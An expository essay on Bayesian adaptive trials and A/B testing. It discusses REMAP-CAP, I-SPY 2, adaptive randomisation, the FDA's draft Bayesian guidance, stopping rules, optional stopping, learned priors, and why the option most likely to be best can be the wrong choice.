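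Gordon and colleagues explain that REMAP-CAP's design allowed it to favour the treatments that looked most promising after each interim analysis. Yet when the control group closed, the trial had assigned more patients to control (412) than to tocilizumab (366). Closing the control group made a clearer difference to patients than adaptive assignment did, because everyone who joined this comparison afterwards received an active drug.

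In the final analysis, sarilumab had a 62.4% probability of being best and tocilizumab 37.6%. At the planned analysis in April 2021, the probability that the two drugs were equivalent had passed the 90% threshold, but it fell to 84.9% once all the outcomes were in. Derde and colleagues still call the drugs equally effective, partly because supplies were short and doctors needed to know that either would do. That is sound advice for a hospital with only one of them in stock, but it is a generous description of the drugs, because the margin for equivalence is wide. It allows an odds ratio of up to 1.2, so the drugs could count as equivalent if a third of patients died on one and about 29% on the other.

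### I-SPY 2 and the chance of success in a later trial

I-SPY 2, an American platform trial of drugs given before breast cancer surgery, also changes patients' chances of being assigned to each drug, but uses a different probability to evaluate the drugs. A drug "graduates" when its predicted chance of succeeding in a later 300-patient trial is at least 85%. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* traces many later platform trials to I-SPY 2's success.

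Let the posterior for a drug's advantage have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the later trial estimate the advantage with standard error t. If that trial needs an estimate of at least 1.96t to succeed, the predicted chance is

Φ((m − 1.96t)/√(s² + t²)).

Rugo and colleagues reported in 2016 that veliparib with carboplatin cleared the cancer in an estimated 51% of patients with triple-negative tumours, compared with 26% of controls. The probability that the combination was better than the control treatment was 99%, and its predicted chance of success was 88%. Their published intervals imply that s is roughly 0.12, and t is about 0.054 for a trial of 300 patients. With these values, the formula gives an 87% chance of success.

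The two probabilities can differ by much more. A drug that almost certainly raises the rate from 26% to 31% has a probability of superiority near 1, but only about a 16% chance of success in a trial of 300 patients. I-SPY 2's rule therefore filters out drugs with small benefits, which suits a programme that selects drugs for expensive trials. REMAP-CAP was used to choose treatments for patients already in its hospitals, for whom even a small reduction in deaths was worth having.

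### Do the patients in the trial benefit?

The British RECOVERY trial also tested tocilizumab for Covid-19 and found it effective, but it kept its assignment chances fixed. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* calls adaptive assignment one of the most controversial features in trial design. Supporters consider it more ethical because more patients are expected to get the better treatment. Critics reply that it has serious drawbacks and little benefit.

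Korn and Freidlin argued against adaptive assignment in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization: Is It Useful?* (2011). They simulated trials of one new treatment against a control, with a yes/no outcome that doctors learn quickly. Adaptive assignment required more patients than equal assignment to reach the same power (the probability of detecting a real difference), and they found no benefit that justified the increase. If a better chance of getting the new treatment would attract more patients to the trial, they preferred a fixed ratio of two to one in its favor.

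A short calculation shows why the gain is small. Suppose 40% of patients respond to the new treatment and 20% to the control. With 100 patients split equally, 30 respond and 70 don't. If two-thirds get the new treatment, 33 in every 100 respond. But the variance of the estimated difference rises by 5%, so the trial needs 105 patients for the same precision, and 70 of them fail to respond, the same number as with the equal split. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the unequal split, because with an equal split the five extra patients would need treatment outside the trial. If all five got the new treatment there, three would fail to respond, making the total 73 rather than 70. Avoiding three failures is worthwhile, but the calculation assumes that the investigators knew from the start which treatment to favour. In an adaptive trial they have to learn this as results arrive,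 so they avoid fewer failures.

Adaptive assignment may also favour the worse treatment. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical Controversies in Clinical Research*, simulated 200-patient trials under four Bayesian adaptive rules and compared them with an equally randomised design that could stop early. The adaptive trials had less power, exaggerated the difference between the treatments, and had a high probability of assigning many more patients to the worse treatment. Thall and Wathen had themselves proposed the tempered rule eight years earlier, which gave their criticism weight.

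The earlier example shows how such an imbalance starts. Suppose the true response rates are 25% for the new treatment and 35% for the control. After 20 patients on each, the new treatment is ahead about 19% of the time. When it leads by 8 responses to 5, Thompson sampling gives it 84% of the next patients, leaving few to correct the control's low observed rate. The tempered rule gives it only 54%, which reduces both the harm when the lead is due to chance and the benefit when it is real. The same process produces the exaggerated differences. A treatment that starts badly gets fewer patients, so its low average is less likely to be corrected, while one that starts too well gets many more, and they bring its average down.

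Supporters of adaptive assignment accept many of these results but deny that they hold in general. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, also found that the rules that sent the most patients to better treatments had much lower power. They proposed a modified rule that protects the control group's share of patients, which recovered the power while keeping much of the benefit. In *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2023), Robertson and colleagues argued that critics had mostly tested variants of Thompson sampling in trials with two treatments. Other rules aim at power or keep the group sizes steadier, and they are much less likely to assign far more patients to the worse treatment.

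Some adaptive rules aim to make estimates more precise rather than to favour the better treatment. In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) study one that gives more trials to options with more variable results. They show that it can estimate the averages more precisely than equal assignment, even in experiments of modest size. But with response rates of 40% and 20%, the ideal split is only 55 to 45, which lowers the variance by about 1%.

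The number of treatments matters more. In a trial of four new treatments and a control, equal assignment gives each group 20% of the patients. The variance of the difference between one new treatment and control is then proportional to 1/0.2 + 1/0.2 = 10. Suppose that one new treatment starts to do better than the others, and the trial moves to 35% for it, 35% for control and 10% for each of the other three. This figure falls to 1/0.35 + 1/0.35 = 5.7, so the most important comparison becomes much more precise, and more patients get the promising treatment. If the trial instead assigns 60% to the leading treatment and only 10% to control, the figure rises to 11.7, and the comparison is less precise than under equal assignment.

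When a trial compares one new treatment with a control, there are no weaker new treatments to take patients from, and moving far from an equal split reduces precision. Korn and Freidlin therefore seem right that equal assignment with a good stopping rule is simpler and loses little in such a trial. Adaptive assignment is worth the added complexity when a trial has several new treatments and keeps its control group large.

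### When the patients change during the trial

All of these comparisons assume that patients who join late have the same prospects as those who join early. If they don't, changing the shares can make two identical treatments look different. In the table, A and B are equally good, but the second hundred patients are healthier than the first, and A's share has risen from 50% to 80% by the time they join. Such a shift would normally follow a lucky start for A, but the example leaves out the luck to isolate the effect of timing.

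| | Survived on A | Survived on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Next 100 patients | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All patients | 81 of 130 (62%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

Someone who looked only at the totals and used flat priors would give A a 0.82 probability of being better. With ten times as many patients in every cell, the probability would be 0.998. More data make this error worse because the estimate of the wrong quantity becomes more precise. An adaptive rule would also raise A's share again because of this false advantage. If the later patients were sicker instead, A would look worse than B.

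The remedy is to compare patients only with others who joined in the same period, then combine the differences. Here both differences are zero, so the probability returns to 0.5. This analysis loses some precision. When a share w of a period's patients gets one treatment and the rest get the other, the period provides 4w(1 − w) times the information of an equal split, if results vary equally under both treatments. With an 80 to 20 split, 100 patients provide as much information as 64 patients split equally.

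REMAP-CAP makes the comparison inside its model, which includes a term for each two-week period of the pandemic. Before the pandemic, the periods were 13 weeks long. The appendix describes a prior under which neighbouring periods are likely to have similar outcomes, so the estimate for a period with few patients also uses data from the periods next to it.

The death rate among tocilizumab patients rose during the trial, from 28% of the first 350 to about 37% of the roughly 593 who came later. The later figures are rough because they come from subtracting the first report's totals from the final ones, and the two reports may not include exactly the same early patients. The control group had closed by then, so its death rate barely changed. As a result, the raw odds of survival on tocilizumab are only 1.16 times those on control, while the adjusted ratio is 1.42. Other care had changed too.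 When they joined, 67% of control patients were taking steroids, compared with 82% of tocilizumab patients and 89% of sarilumab patients. Derde and colleagues list new variants, vaccination and changes in background care as possible reasons for a trend, and warn against reading too much into the unadjusted death rates.

The adjustment relies on an indirect comparison, because no new patients were assigned to control after November 2020. The model compares later anakinra patients with later tocilizumab patients, and uses earlier patients to compare tocilizumab with control. This works if tocilizumab's odds ratio against control stayed the same. If the drug became less effective as the virus and the standard treatment changed, the model would attribute its poorer results to the period and make anakinra look better than it was. Derde and colleagues cite studies in which this type of adjustment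 had little risk of bias even when outcomes drifted. Those studies support the method where the drift affects all treatments alike, which could be checked only with patients assigned to control at the same time.

### What the FDA's draft guidance requires

Researchers may have good reasons to stop a trial at a posterior probability of 99%, but a company that wants to sell a drug must also persuade a regulator. On January 12, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* and asked for comments by March 13. The draft is not binding, and it mainly concerns the analysis used to judge whether a drug works, so it does not settle the dispute over adaptive assignment.

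The usual criterion for success in a Bayesian trial, according to the draft, has the form

Pr(d > a) > c.

Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. REMAP-CAP's efficacy test has this form, with an odds ratio above 1 as the benefit and c = 0.99. The draft gives several ways to choose a and c.

One is to calibrate them to an error rate. Conventional trials usually limit the chance of declaring success for a drug with no effect to 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour. For a trial meant to show superiority, a is then zero, and the company looks for a value of c that keeps the error rate within the limit. With a flat prior, normal results and a single analysis, c is 0.975 because of the link between posterior probabilities and one-sided p-values. With several analyses or changing assignment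 chances, the company usually has to simulate the trial many times to find c. The FDA considers this calibration suitable when a company uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior contains little information.

However, calibrating the success criterion can cancel the effect of a sceptical prior. Suppose a trial has a single analysis, and the prior for the effect is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the estimate. A conventional trial just succeeds when the estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The sceptical prior halves that estimate and divides its uncertainty by √2, so the posterior probability of a benefit is Φ(1.386), or 0.917. A company that calibrated its criterion would therefore set c = 0.917, and its trial would succeed on the same data as with a flat prior and c = 0.975.

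The FDA therefore also allows a direct reading of the posterior, provided that the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. If the probability that a drug works is 0.98, the FDA can judge whether a 0.02 probability that it doesn't work is acceptable for this disease and this drug. Another option is to choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm from approving a useless drug, the harm from rejecting a useful one, and the drug's side effects.

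The two approaches measure different mistakes. An error rate of 2.5% is the chance that a drug with no effect succeeds in a trial, whereas a direct reading gives the chance that a drug that has just succeeded doesn't work. Suppose that 10 of 100 new drugs work, and that trials detect 80% of the effective ones. Eight effective drugs succeed, and so do about two of the 90 ineffective ones, so roughly a fifth of the successful drugs don't work, even though every trial kept to the 2.5% error rate. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that the effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule to an error rate is still unclear, and cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who objects that combining the two creates confusion because someone deciding about a drug needs the probability that it works.

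The objection holds only if the prior is sound. A company has an interest in choosing an optimistic prior, and the FDA asks it to specify and justify its choice in the protocol before the trial begins. If the prior borrows from earlier studies, the company should show that those studies are relevant and of good quality, and that it did not pick only the favourable ones. It should also simulate what would happen if the new results conflicted with the old. The draft gives the example of a drug that already works in adults and is now being tested in children. If the adult results entered the prior at full weight, they could meet the criterion for success before any child had taken part, so the FDA expects the company to discount them.

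According to the draft, a vague prior is not automatically safe either. When data are few, it can give weight to effects known to be unlikely, which was the problem with flat priors for MacAlister's 24 patients. The FDA suggests that a company could consider a sceptical prior if closely related drugs have failed. In an adaptive trial, such a prior can also replace a stricter stopping threshold, because a lucky early run must then be much longer to stop the trial.

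## Website tests: stopping when one version is probably better

A company that tests versions of a web page doesn't need a regulator's approval to adopt one, and it can usually change back easily if it chose wrongly. Google's testing service for website owners took advantage of this. Google statistician Steven Scott described the method in Google Analytics (2013). Twice a day, the service updated the posterior for each version's conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase or another action the owner wants. It then used Thompson sampling to divide the next visits among the versions.

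The visitors would have come to the site anyway, so the main cost of a test is the sales lost by showing people an inferior page. In *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, Scott (2014) gives this as the reason to shift visitors towards the better version during the test and to stop as soon as continuing would gain little.

### Google's stopping rule

By default, a test ran for at least two weeks. This protected against a problem Scott describes, in which version A is slightly better on weekdays, when people browse, and version B is much better at weekends, when they buy. On a busy site, the calculated probability that A is better could get close to 1 before the first weekend.

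After two weeks, the service could stop the test if there was at least a 95% probability that a new version was better than the original, or if the "value remaining" in the test had become small.

Value remaining measures how much the owner might still gain by switching away from the champion, which is Scott's name for the version with the highest probability of being best. The computer draws one set of conversion rates from the posterior, subtracts the champion's rate from the highest rate in the set, and divides the difference by the champion's rate. It repeats this many times. In most draws the champion has the highest rate, so the result is zero. The value remaining is the 95th percentile of the results.

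Google stopped a test when this figure fell below 1%. If the champion converts 4% of visits, 1% of that is 0.04 percentage points, or 4 conversions in 10,000 visits. At that point, there is at most a 5% chance that another version would bring in more than 4 extra conversions per 10,000 visits.

### The comparison with a fixed-size test

Scott simulated a site with 100 visits a day, an original page that converts 4% of them and a new version that converts 5%. A conventional test with a 95% chance of detecting this difference needs 22,330 visits, or 223 days. In 500 simulations, Google's method finished 175 days earlier and saved 97.5 conversions on average. It picked the better version 482 times, or 96.4%. Only five runs took longer than the conventional test.

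The difference was larger with six versions. The conventional test has to allow for five comparisons with the original, which raises its length to 919 days. Google's method took 88 days on average and saved 1,173 conversions.

These savings come partly from adapting the test and partly from dropping the limit on false alarms. The conventional test must declare a difference between two equal pages no more than 5% of the time, while Google's method had no such limit. Suppose the owner of the two-version site drops the limit too, shows each page to equal numbers of visitors and adopts whichever does better. About 2,780 visits to each page are then enough, by a normal approximation, to be right 96.4% of the time. That takes 56 days, compared with an average of 48 for Google's method. The equal split loses about 28 conversions during the test and Google's method about 14. Adapting the test therefore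 halves the lost conversions and saves about a week. Most of the 175 days saved come from giving up the protection against false alarms.

Small differences are harder to detect. In another simulation, Scott compared conversion rates of 0.1% and 0.11% and stopped when the value remaining fell below 1%. The method chose correctly in 84 of 100 runs. Of these runs, 29 ended within 36,500 visits, although a conventional test would need about 4.5 million. Since 36,500 visits produce only about 40 conversions in total, the runs that ended this early relied on very little evidence.

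### Three rules on the same data

Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, describes a different rule for another commercial testing service. He objects that the probability of superiority "treats all errors as equally bad". His rule stops the test when some version's expected loss falls below a tolerance, which the owner sets at a loss too small to matter.

For two versions, it is easy to compare the rules. Let the leader's advantage have a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s. The value remaining, before dividing by the conversion rate, is

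1.645s − m, or zero if this is negative.

With two versions, the 95th percentile of the possible gain reaches zero exactly when the leader's probability of superiority reaches 0.95, so the value-remaining rule always stops at least as early as a 0.95 threshold. The same is true with many versions, because that percentile is zero if the leader is best in more than 95% of draws.

The table shows one imaginary test at four points, with flat priors and equal numbers of visitors to each version. Version A is ahead throughout. The thresholds are a probability of 0.95, an expected loss of 0.01 percentage points, and a value remaining of 1% of A's rate, which is about 0.05 points. The losses and values are in percentage points.

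| Visitors to each version | Conversions, A and B | Probability that A is better | Expected loss from adopting A | Value remaining | Rules that would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 and 43 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 0 | Probability, value remaining |
| 10,000 | 520 and 500 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.31 | None |
| 100,000 | 5,100 and 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.06 | Expected loss |
| 1,000,000 | 50,100 and 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.008 | 0.04 | Expected loss, value remaining |

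After 1,000 visitors per version, two of the rules would stop the test on a lead that later almost disappears. The expected-loss rule would continue, because in the 4% of cases where A is worse, it is worse by 0.4 points on average. The value-remaining rule leaves out those cases because it uses only the 95th percentile. After 100,000 visitors per version, A is worse in 15% of cases, but by an average of only 0.05 points in those cases, so the expected-loss rule stops the test.

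Scott recommends value remaining partly because it can end a test between equally good versions, which might otherwise go on indefinitely, but this can still take a very long time. When two versions both convert 5% of visitors, s must fall to about 0.03 points, which takes roughly a million visitors per version. Loecher (2021), in *The Perils of Misspecified Priors and Optional Stopping in Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated ten identical versions with a 5% conversion rate and flat priors. After 500,000 visits in total, the value remaining hadn't fallen below 1% in any run.

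### The dispute over checking every day

All three rules let the owner check the results as often as they like. With p-values, frequent checking is a well-known mistake. Someone who stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will declare far more than 5% of equal pages different. Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian tests have the same problem, and two statements about a 0.95 threshold seem to support opposite answers:

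- If the true differences between versions follow the prior, at least 95% of the tests that stop on first reaching 0.95 have picked the better version.
- If two versions are exactly equal, a test with no time limit will eventually reach 0.95 for one of them.

Both are true. To see why the first is, suppose we ran a huge number of tests whose true conversion rates came from the prior, and grouped the stopped tests so that those in each group had identical complete records. The posterior probability for a record is the share of tests in its group where the chosen version really is better. Stopping doesn't change this share, because the stopping rule uses only the record and so treats every test in the group the same way. The share is at least 95% in every group, so it is also at least 95% across all the stopped tests.

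Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), working at Microsoft, prove a general version of this result in *Continuous monitoring of A/B tests without pain*. Their proof requires that the stopping rule use only the data collected so far and that the analysis include all of those data. An owner who finishes a test and then goes back to the day the result looked best breaks the first condition. A team that keeps modifying and retesting a feature, and reports only the test that succeeded, breaks the second.

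Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, had shown the same thing by simulating 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. He stopped each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for or against an effect, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the ratio of those with an effect to those without matched those odds, apart from random error.

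With flat priors and plenty of data, the probability that one version is better depends only on z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The probability reaches 0.95 for one version or the other when z goes above 1.645 or below −1.645. If the versions are equal, there is about a 10% chance of this at any one check. A check after 100 times as many visitors depends almost entirely on new data, so its result is nearly independent of the first. If a test of two equal versions never ends, the probability will eventually reach 0.95 for one of them.

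In practice this doesn't take long. Loecher (2018), in *Are Multi-Armed Bandits Susceptible to Peeking?*, simulated two identical pages with a 5% conversion rate, each with 100 visitors a day. The owner checked daily from the end of the second week and could also declare a tie when the value remaining fell below 1%. Within 200 days, about a quarter of the tests had ended with a winner. This fraction understates the problem because, with so few visitors, the value remaining can fall below 1% only if one version has at least a 0.92 probability of being better, so even the tests that ended in ties had nearly produced a winner.

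### Which question does each statement answer?

The first statement is about how often declared winners are really better, and the second is about how often tests of equal versions produce a winner. The FDA's direct reading of the posterior and its limit on the error rate differ in the same way. A continuous prior gives exact equality zero probability, so the average in the first statement doesn't include tests of equal versions.

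Very small differences do count in the first statement, and for them the choice is often wrong. Loecher simulated two versions with flat priors. The method chose correctly about 95% of the time when their rates were 1 percentage point apart, but only about 60% of the time when they were 0.05 points apart. A 95% average over the prior can include many poor decisions about small differences if there are enough large differences to offset them.

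Deng and colleagues calculated both answers from the same 100,000 simulated tests. Half had no effect and half had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They declared an effect when the posterior odds reached 9 to 1, so at most 10% of those declarations should be wrong.

| | One check, after 100 observations | A check after every observation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without an effect that declared one | 1.8% | 6.0% |
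| Tests with an effect that detected it | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Declared effects that were false | 3.7% | 9% |

Frequent checks more than tripled the false alarms among tests with no effect, but the share of declarations that were false stayed within the promised 10%. The single check was stricter than necessary because many of its declarations had odds far above 9 to 1. Molas (2025), in *Bayesian A/B testing is not immune to peeking*, likewise concludes that a fixed 95% threshold keeps its meaning at every check but doesn't limit false alarms.

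An owner who wants to limit false positives can instead stop when the Bayes factor in favour of a difference reaches 20. When there is no difference, the average Bayes factor over many tests stays at 1, however long they run. If more than one test in 20 ever reached 20, stopping each of those tests at that moment would push the average above 1. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the owner checks.

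This guarantee requires stronger evidence before stopping. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) gives the formula for the Bayes factor when measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the effect has a standard normal prior. To reach a Bayes factor of 20, the average must be 3.3 standard errors from zero after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000. With a flat prior, the 0.95 threshold requires only 1.645 standard errors at any sample size.

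De Heide and Grünwald accept Rouder's result but question how useful it is to people who choose a prior for convenience. The Cauchy distribution, a popular default, can imply a chance of more than one in 20 that a new fertiliser makes two-metre corn grow at least six metres taller. Nobody believes this, so an average over such a prior doesn't describe real experiments. When they fixed the true effect at a plausible 0.3 standard deviations, the stated odds were roughly right for experiments of fixed length but, on average, much too high with early stopping.

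Frequent checking leaves a posterior valid but makes the conclusions depend more on the prior, which I think is the most useful way to put the disagreement.

### What a false winner costs

Whether false alarms matter depends on what it costs to adopt a version that is no better. Scott (2010) argues in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* that when switching costs little, almost all the loss comes from failing to adopt a better version.

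The expected-loss rule applies this view in full. If two versions are equal, the expected loss from either one eventually falls below the tolerance, and the experimenter chooses whichever is slightly ahead. In its 2026 explanation of why it doesn't use Bayesian tests, Spotify puts the resulting false positive rate at around 50% with a flat prior.

A simulation by a data scientist at Stack Exchange, published in R-bloggers' *Is Bayesian A/B Testing Immune to Peeking?*, shows when the rule keeps the average loss within the chosen tolerance. The original page had a click rate of 0.1% and the new one 0.09%, and the tolerance was 10 clicks per million views. The rule adopted the worse page in 2.5% of tests with one check after 20 days, and in 11.8% with daily checks. Each wrong choice loses 100 clicks per million views, so daily checks raised the average loss from 2.5 to 11.8 clicks per million,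 slightly over the tolerance. This happened because the new page was worse in every test, whereas the prior allowed either page to be better. When the simulated rates were drawn from the prior, the average loss stayed within the tolerance even with daily checks.

The data scientist still decided against the rule, partly because a false winner can mislead developers. A team might spend five weeks on five features that all win their tests, then find that the click rate hasn't moved. New code also needs maintenance. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), by Spotify's experimentation team, finds that expected-loss stopping minimises regret only when adopting a useless version does very little harm, at most a few percent of a typical real improvement.

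That is a good reason to include every cost in the calculation, but not a reason to reject expected loss. If a new version costs as much to maintain as 0.1 points of conversion are worth, the owner can subtract 0.1 points from its rate before comparing it with the original. The Spotify team also shows that for many natural cost functions, a threshold on the Bayes factor is close to the best rule, and it limits false alarms. The team knows of no commercial testing service that offers this rule.

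### Learning the prior from past tests

A company that has run hundreds of tests can use their results to estimate how large the differences between versions usually are. Deng and colleagues suggest a model in which a share of past tests had no effect and the effects in the rest followed a normal distribution around zero. The company estimates the share and the width of the distribution, then keeps both fixed during the new test.

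Leave out the share with no effect, to keep the arithmetic simple. If true differences have standard deviation τ around zero, and a test estimates a difference of d with standard error s, the posterior mean is

d × τ²/(τ² + s²).

In the imaginary test above, version A led by 1.7 points after 1,000 visitors each, with a standard error of about 1 point. If past differences had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the posterior mean of A's lead is only about 0.2 points. The probability that A is better falls from 0.96 to 0.72, so the test continues.

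The adjustment matters more when a test includes many versions, because the apparent winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose a company shows each of 20 versions to 2,000 visitors, and the versions' true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The standard error of each observed rate is about 0.49 points. On average, the highest observed rate will be 6.0%, but the true rate of that version will be only 5.2%. The observed rate therefore exaggerates the winner's advantage over the average version nearly fivefold, while the posterior mean of the winner's rate, computed with the right prior, is correct on average.

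When some versions have had more visitors than others, the prior can also change which one leads. Suppose one version has 15 conversions from 200 visitors (7.5%) and another has 560 from 10,000 (5.6%). With flat priors, the first has about a 0.89 probability of being better. With the prior from the last example, the first version's estimate falls to 5.1% and the second's to 5.3%, and the first's probability of being better drops to 0.18.

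Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's estimated effect, as it probably did for tocilizumab in REMAP-CAP. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, the true effect was 0.2, but the estimates averaged 0.37 in tests that stopped early and declared an effect. If the prior is right, the posterior mean needs no further correction for early stopping, for the same reason that the posterior probability needs none.

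### When the learned prior is wrong

To measure how much a wrong prior can matter, Loecher simulated ten versions at a time, with true rates drawn from a known distribution. He analysed them with a flat prior, the correct prior, and a prior whose mean was a third of the true mean. The table shows the results of stopping when the value remaining fell below 1%, with a limit of 500,000 visits.

| True rates | Prior used | Tests that met the rule | Correct choices among these |
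|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | Flat | 75% | 98% |
| | Correct | 83% | 96% |
| | Mistaken | 100% | 49% |
| Close together | Flat | 21% | 94% |
| | Correct | 39% | 96% |
| | Mistaken | 100% | 27% |

The flat prior was slow but fairly safe. With the correct prior, more tests finished, and about 95% of those led to the right choice, as intended. With the mistaken prior, every test finished, but most led to the wrong choice.

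For example, suppose the prior puts every version's conversion rate at about 2%, with the weight of 350 visitors, but two versions both have a true rate of 6%. The first has had 1,000 visitors and 60 conversions, and the second 50 visitors and 3 conversions. The posterior means are 5.0% and 2.5%, because only the first has enough data to outweigh the prior. The probability that the first is better is about 0.99, although both have converted 6% of their visitors. Thompson sampling then sends nearly all new visitors to the first version, so the second never gets the data that would correct its estimate.

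A prior learned from past tests is unlikely to be that far off, but Spotify describes two ways it can go wrong. The company may have kept only the tests that produced a winner, which makes large effects look more common than they are. It may also have combined measures that behave differently. At Spotify's example company, new features rarely change the sign-up rate but easily change how often people click on recommendations.

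Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 points for sign-ups and 1 point for clicks, and a test estimates an effect of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. The right estimate is 0.2 points if the test measured sign-ups and 0.8 if it measured clicks. A single normal prior that pools equal numbers of both kinds of test gives 0.68 for both, which is more than three times the right estimate for sign-ups and too low for clicks.

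In the Spotify team's simulations, using a well-calibrated prior from past tests gave the most accurate estimates of any method, but detected no more real effects than a conventional test with planned interim checks. Priors built only from winning tests, or from tests pooled across programmes, made the estimates less accurate. Spotify also says that building a reliable prior can take more than 200 past tests, and that effects may shrink as a product matures and the easy improvements run out. It decided that maintaining a prior for every measure wasn't worth it, though it thinks a company with one mature programme and statisticians to maintain the prior could benefit.

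## Jackson's three drugs: when the option most likely to be best is the wrong choice

In 1991 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which choosing the option most likely to be best could kill someone. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

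Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that it has zero probability of being the best of the three and that B and C each have a probability of one half. Mason (2017) points out in *Do the Right Thing* that the sensible choice isn't even an attempt to pick the act most likely to be best.

Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, uses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's numbers for the case, in which a complete cure is worth 50, partial relief 40 and death −100. If drug A is certain to give partial relief, it is worth 40. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. The best drug is always worth 50, so the expected loss is 10 for drug A and 75 for either of the others.

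Suppose Jill now finds evidence that B is the cure, with probability q. Prescribing B is better than prescribing A if

50q − 100(1 − q) > 40,

which requires q to exceed 14/15, or about 93%. If death counted as −10,000 instead of −100, the required probability would be 99.9%. The right threshold depends on what the patient stands to gain or lose, and the probability of being best leaves this out.

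Donald Regan had published a case with the same structure in 1980. *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, by Muñoz and Spencer, discusses a version in which 100 miners are all in one of two shafts and water is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns ten. With no evidence about where the miners are, guessing which shaft to block saves 50 on average, while blocking neither saves 90 for certain. The case shows that a person should sometimes choose an option they know is not the best.

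Philosophers disagree about whether Jill "ought", in the primary sense, to give the drug that would cure her patient. Their dispute makes little difference to what she should do, because she can't tell which drug that is.

Smith adds a case in which the doctor, Harry, has no probabilities at all. He can leave a patient's tremor untreated, which might cost her the use of a foot, or try one of two treatments that might cost her the use of a hand. A reliable colleague tells him only that leaving the tremor alone does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that Harry should still leave it alone, and concludes that maximising expected value can't be the whole account of what he ought to do. A Bayesian could reply that this is Jackson's case again, with the colleague's expected values in place of the unknown true means, and that Harry's own average over what the colleague might know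 can still favour leaving the tremor alone.

### The same problem with ordinary posteriors

The problem doesn't depend on a lethal drug. In the following table, three options have independent normal posteriors.

| Option | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Probability of being best | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.061 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.071 |

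Option A has the highest mean, and it beats each rival with probability Φ(0.01/√(0.01² + 0.10²)), or 0.54. But to be best it must beat both. If A's mean were exactly 0.50, each rival would fall below it with probability 0.54, and both would do so with probability 0.54², or 0.29. B and C share the other 0.71 equally.

More rivals make this worse. With ten rivals like B, A's probability of being best would be about 0.003, and each rival's would be about 0.10. A would still have the highest mean and be more likely than not to beat any one of them. A would be in nearly the same position as Jackson's drug A.

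A is the best choice for anyone who has to adopt an option now. If more trials are possible, it is better to try B and C, because either might turn out to be much better than A. Thompson sampling would give B and C together 71% of the trials. A high probability of being best is therefore a better reason to try an option than to adopt it.

### Probabilities that run in a circle

In the last example, the comparisons between pairs did at least favour the right option. With other posteriors, they may not produce a ranking at all. *Nontransitive dice are unsurprising* (2013) gives a compact example with three-sided dice:

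- die A has the numbers 3, 4 and 8,
- die B has 2, 6 and 7,
- die C has 1, 5 and 9.

Each die can stand for a posterior that gives an option's mean three equally likely values. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine combinations.

Each die has one low number (1 to 3), one medium (4 to 6) and one high (7 to 9). When two dice land on different kinds, the higher kind wins, and each die is equally likely to have it. Any advantage comes from the rolls in which both land on the same kind. A beats B on low and high numbers, B beats C on low and medium, and C beats A on medium and high. Majority votes can form the same cycle, with each kind of number corresponding to one voter's ranking.

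The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described circles of this kind in 1959, and Martin Gardner made such dice famous in a magazine column in 1970. Such circles may not be rare. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) conjectures that, for certain random dice with very many sides, C has an almost even chance of beating A even when A beats B and B beats C.

This circle is harmless for someone choosing an option to adopt, because all three dice have a mean of 5 and so all three options have the same expected loss.

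The statistician Colin Blyth discussed several such paradoxes in 1972. In one of them, the option that wins every comparison between two is the least likely to come first among three. These wheels show how that can happen:

| Wheel | Possible scores | Mean score | Results in pairs | Chance of the highest score among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 3 | 3.00 | Beats B 56% of the time and C 51% | 29% |
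| B | 2 (56%), 4 (22%) or 6 (22%) | 3.32 | Beats C 62% of the time | 33% |
| C | 1 (51%) or 5 (49%) | 2.96 | Loses to both more often than not | 38% |

If the wheels are posteriors for the means of three options, A is more likely than not to be better than each of the others in a pairwise comparison, C is the most likely to be the best of the three, and B has the highest posterior mean. Someone who wants the smallest expected loss should adopt B.

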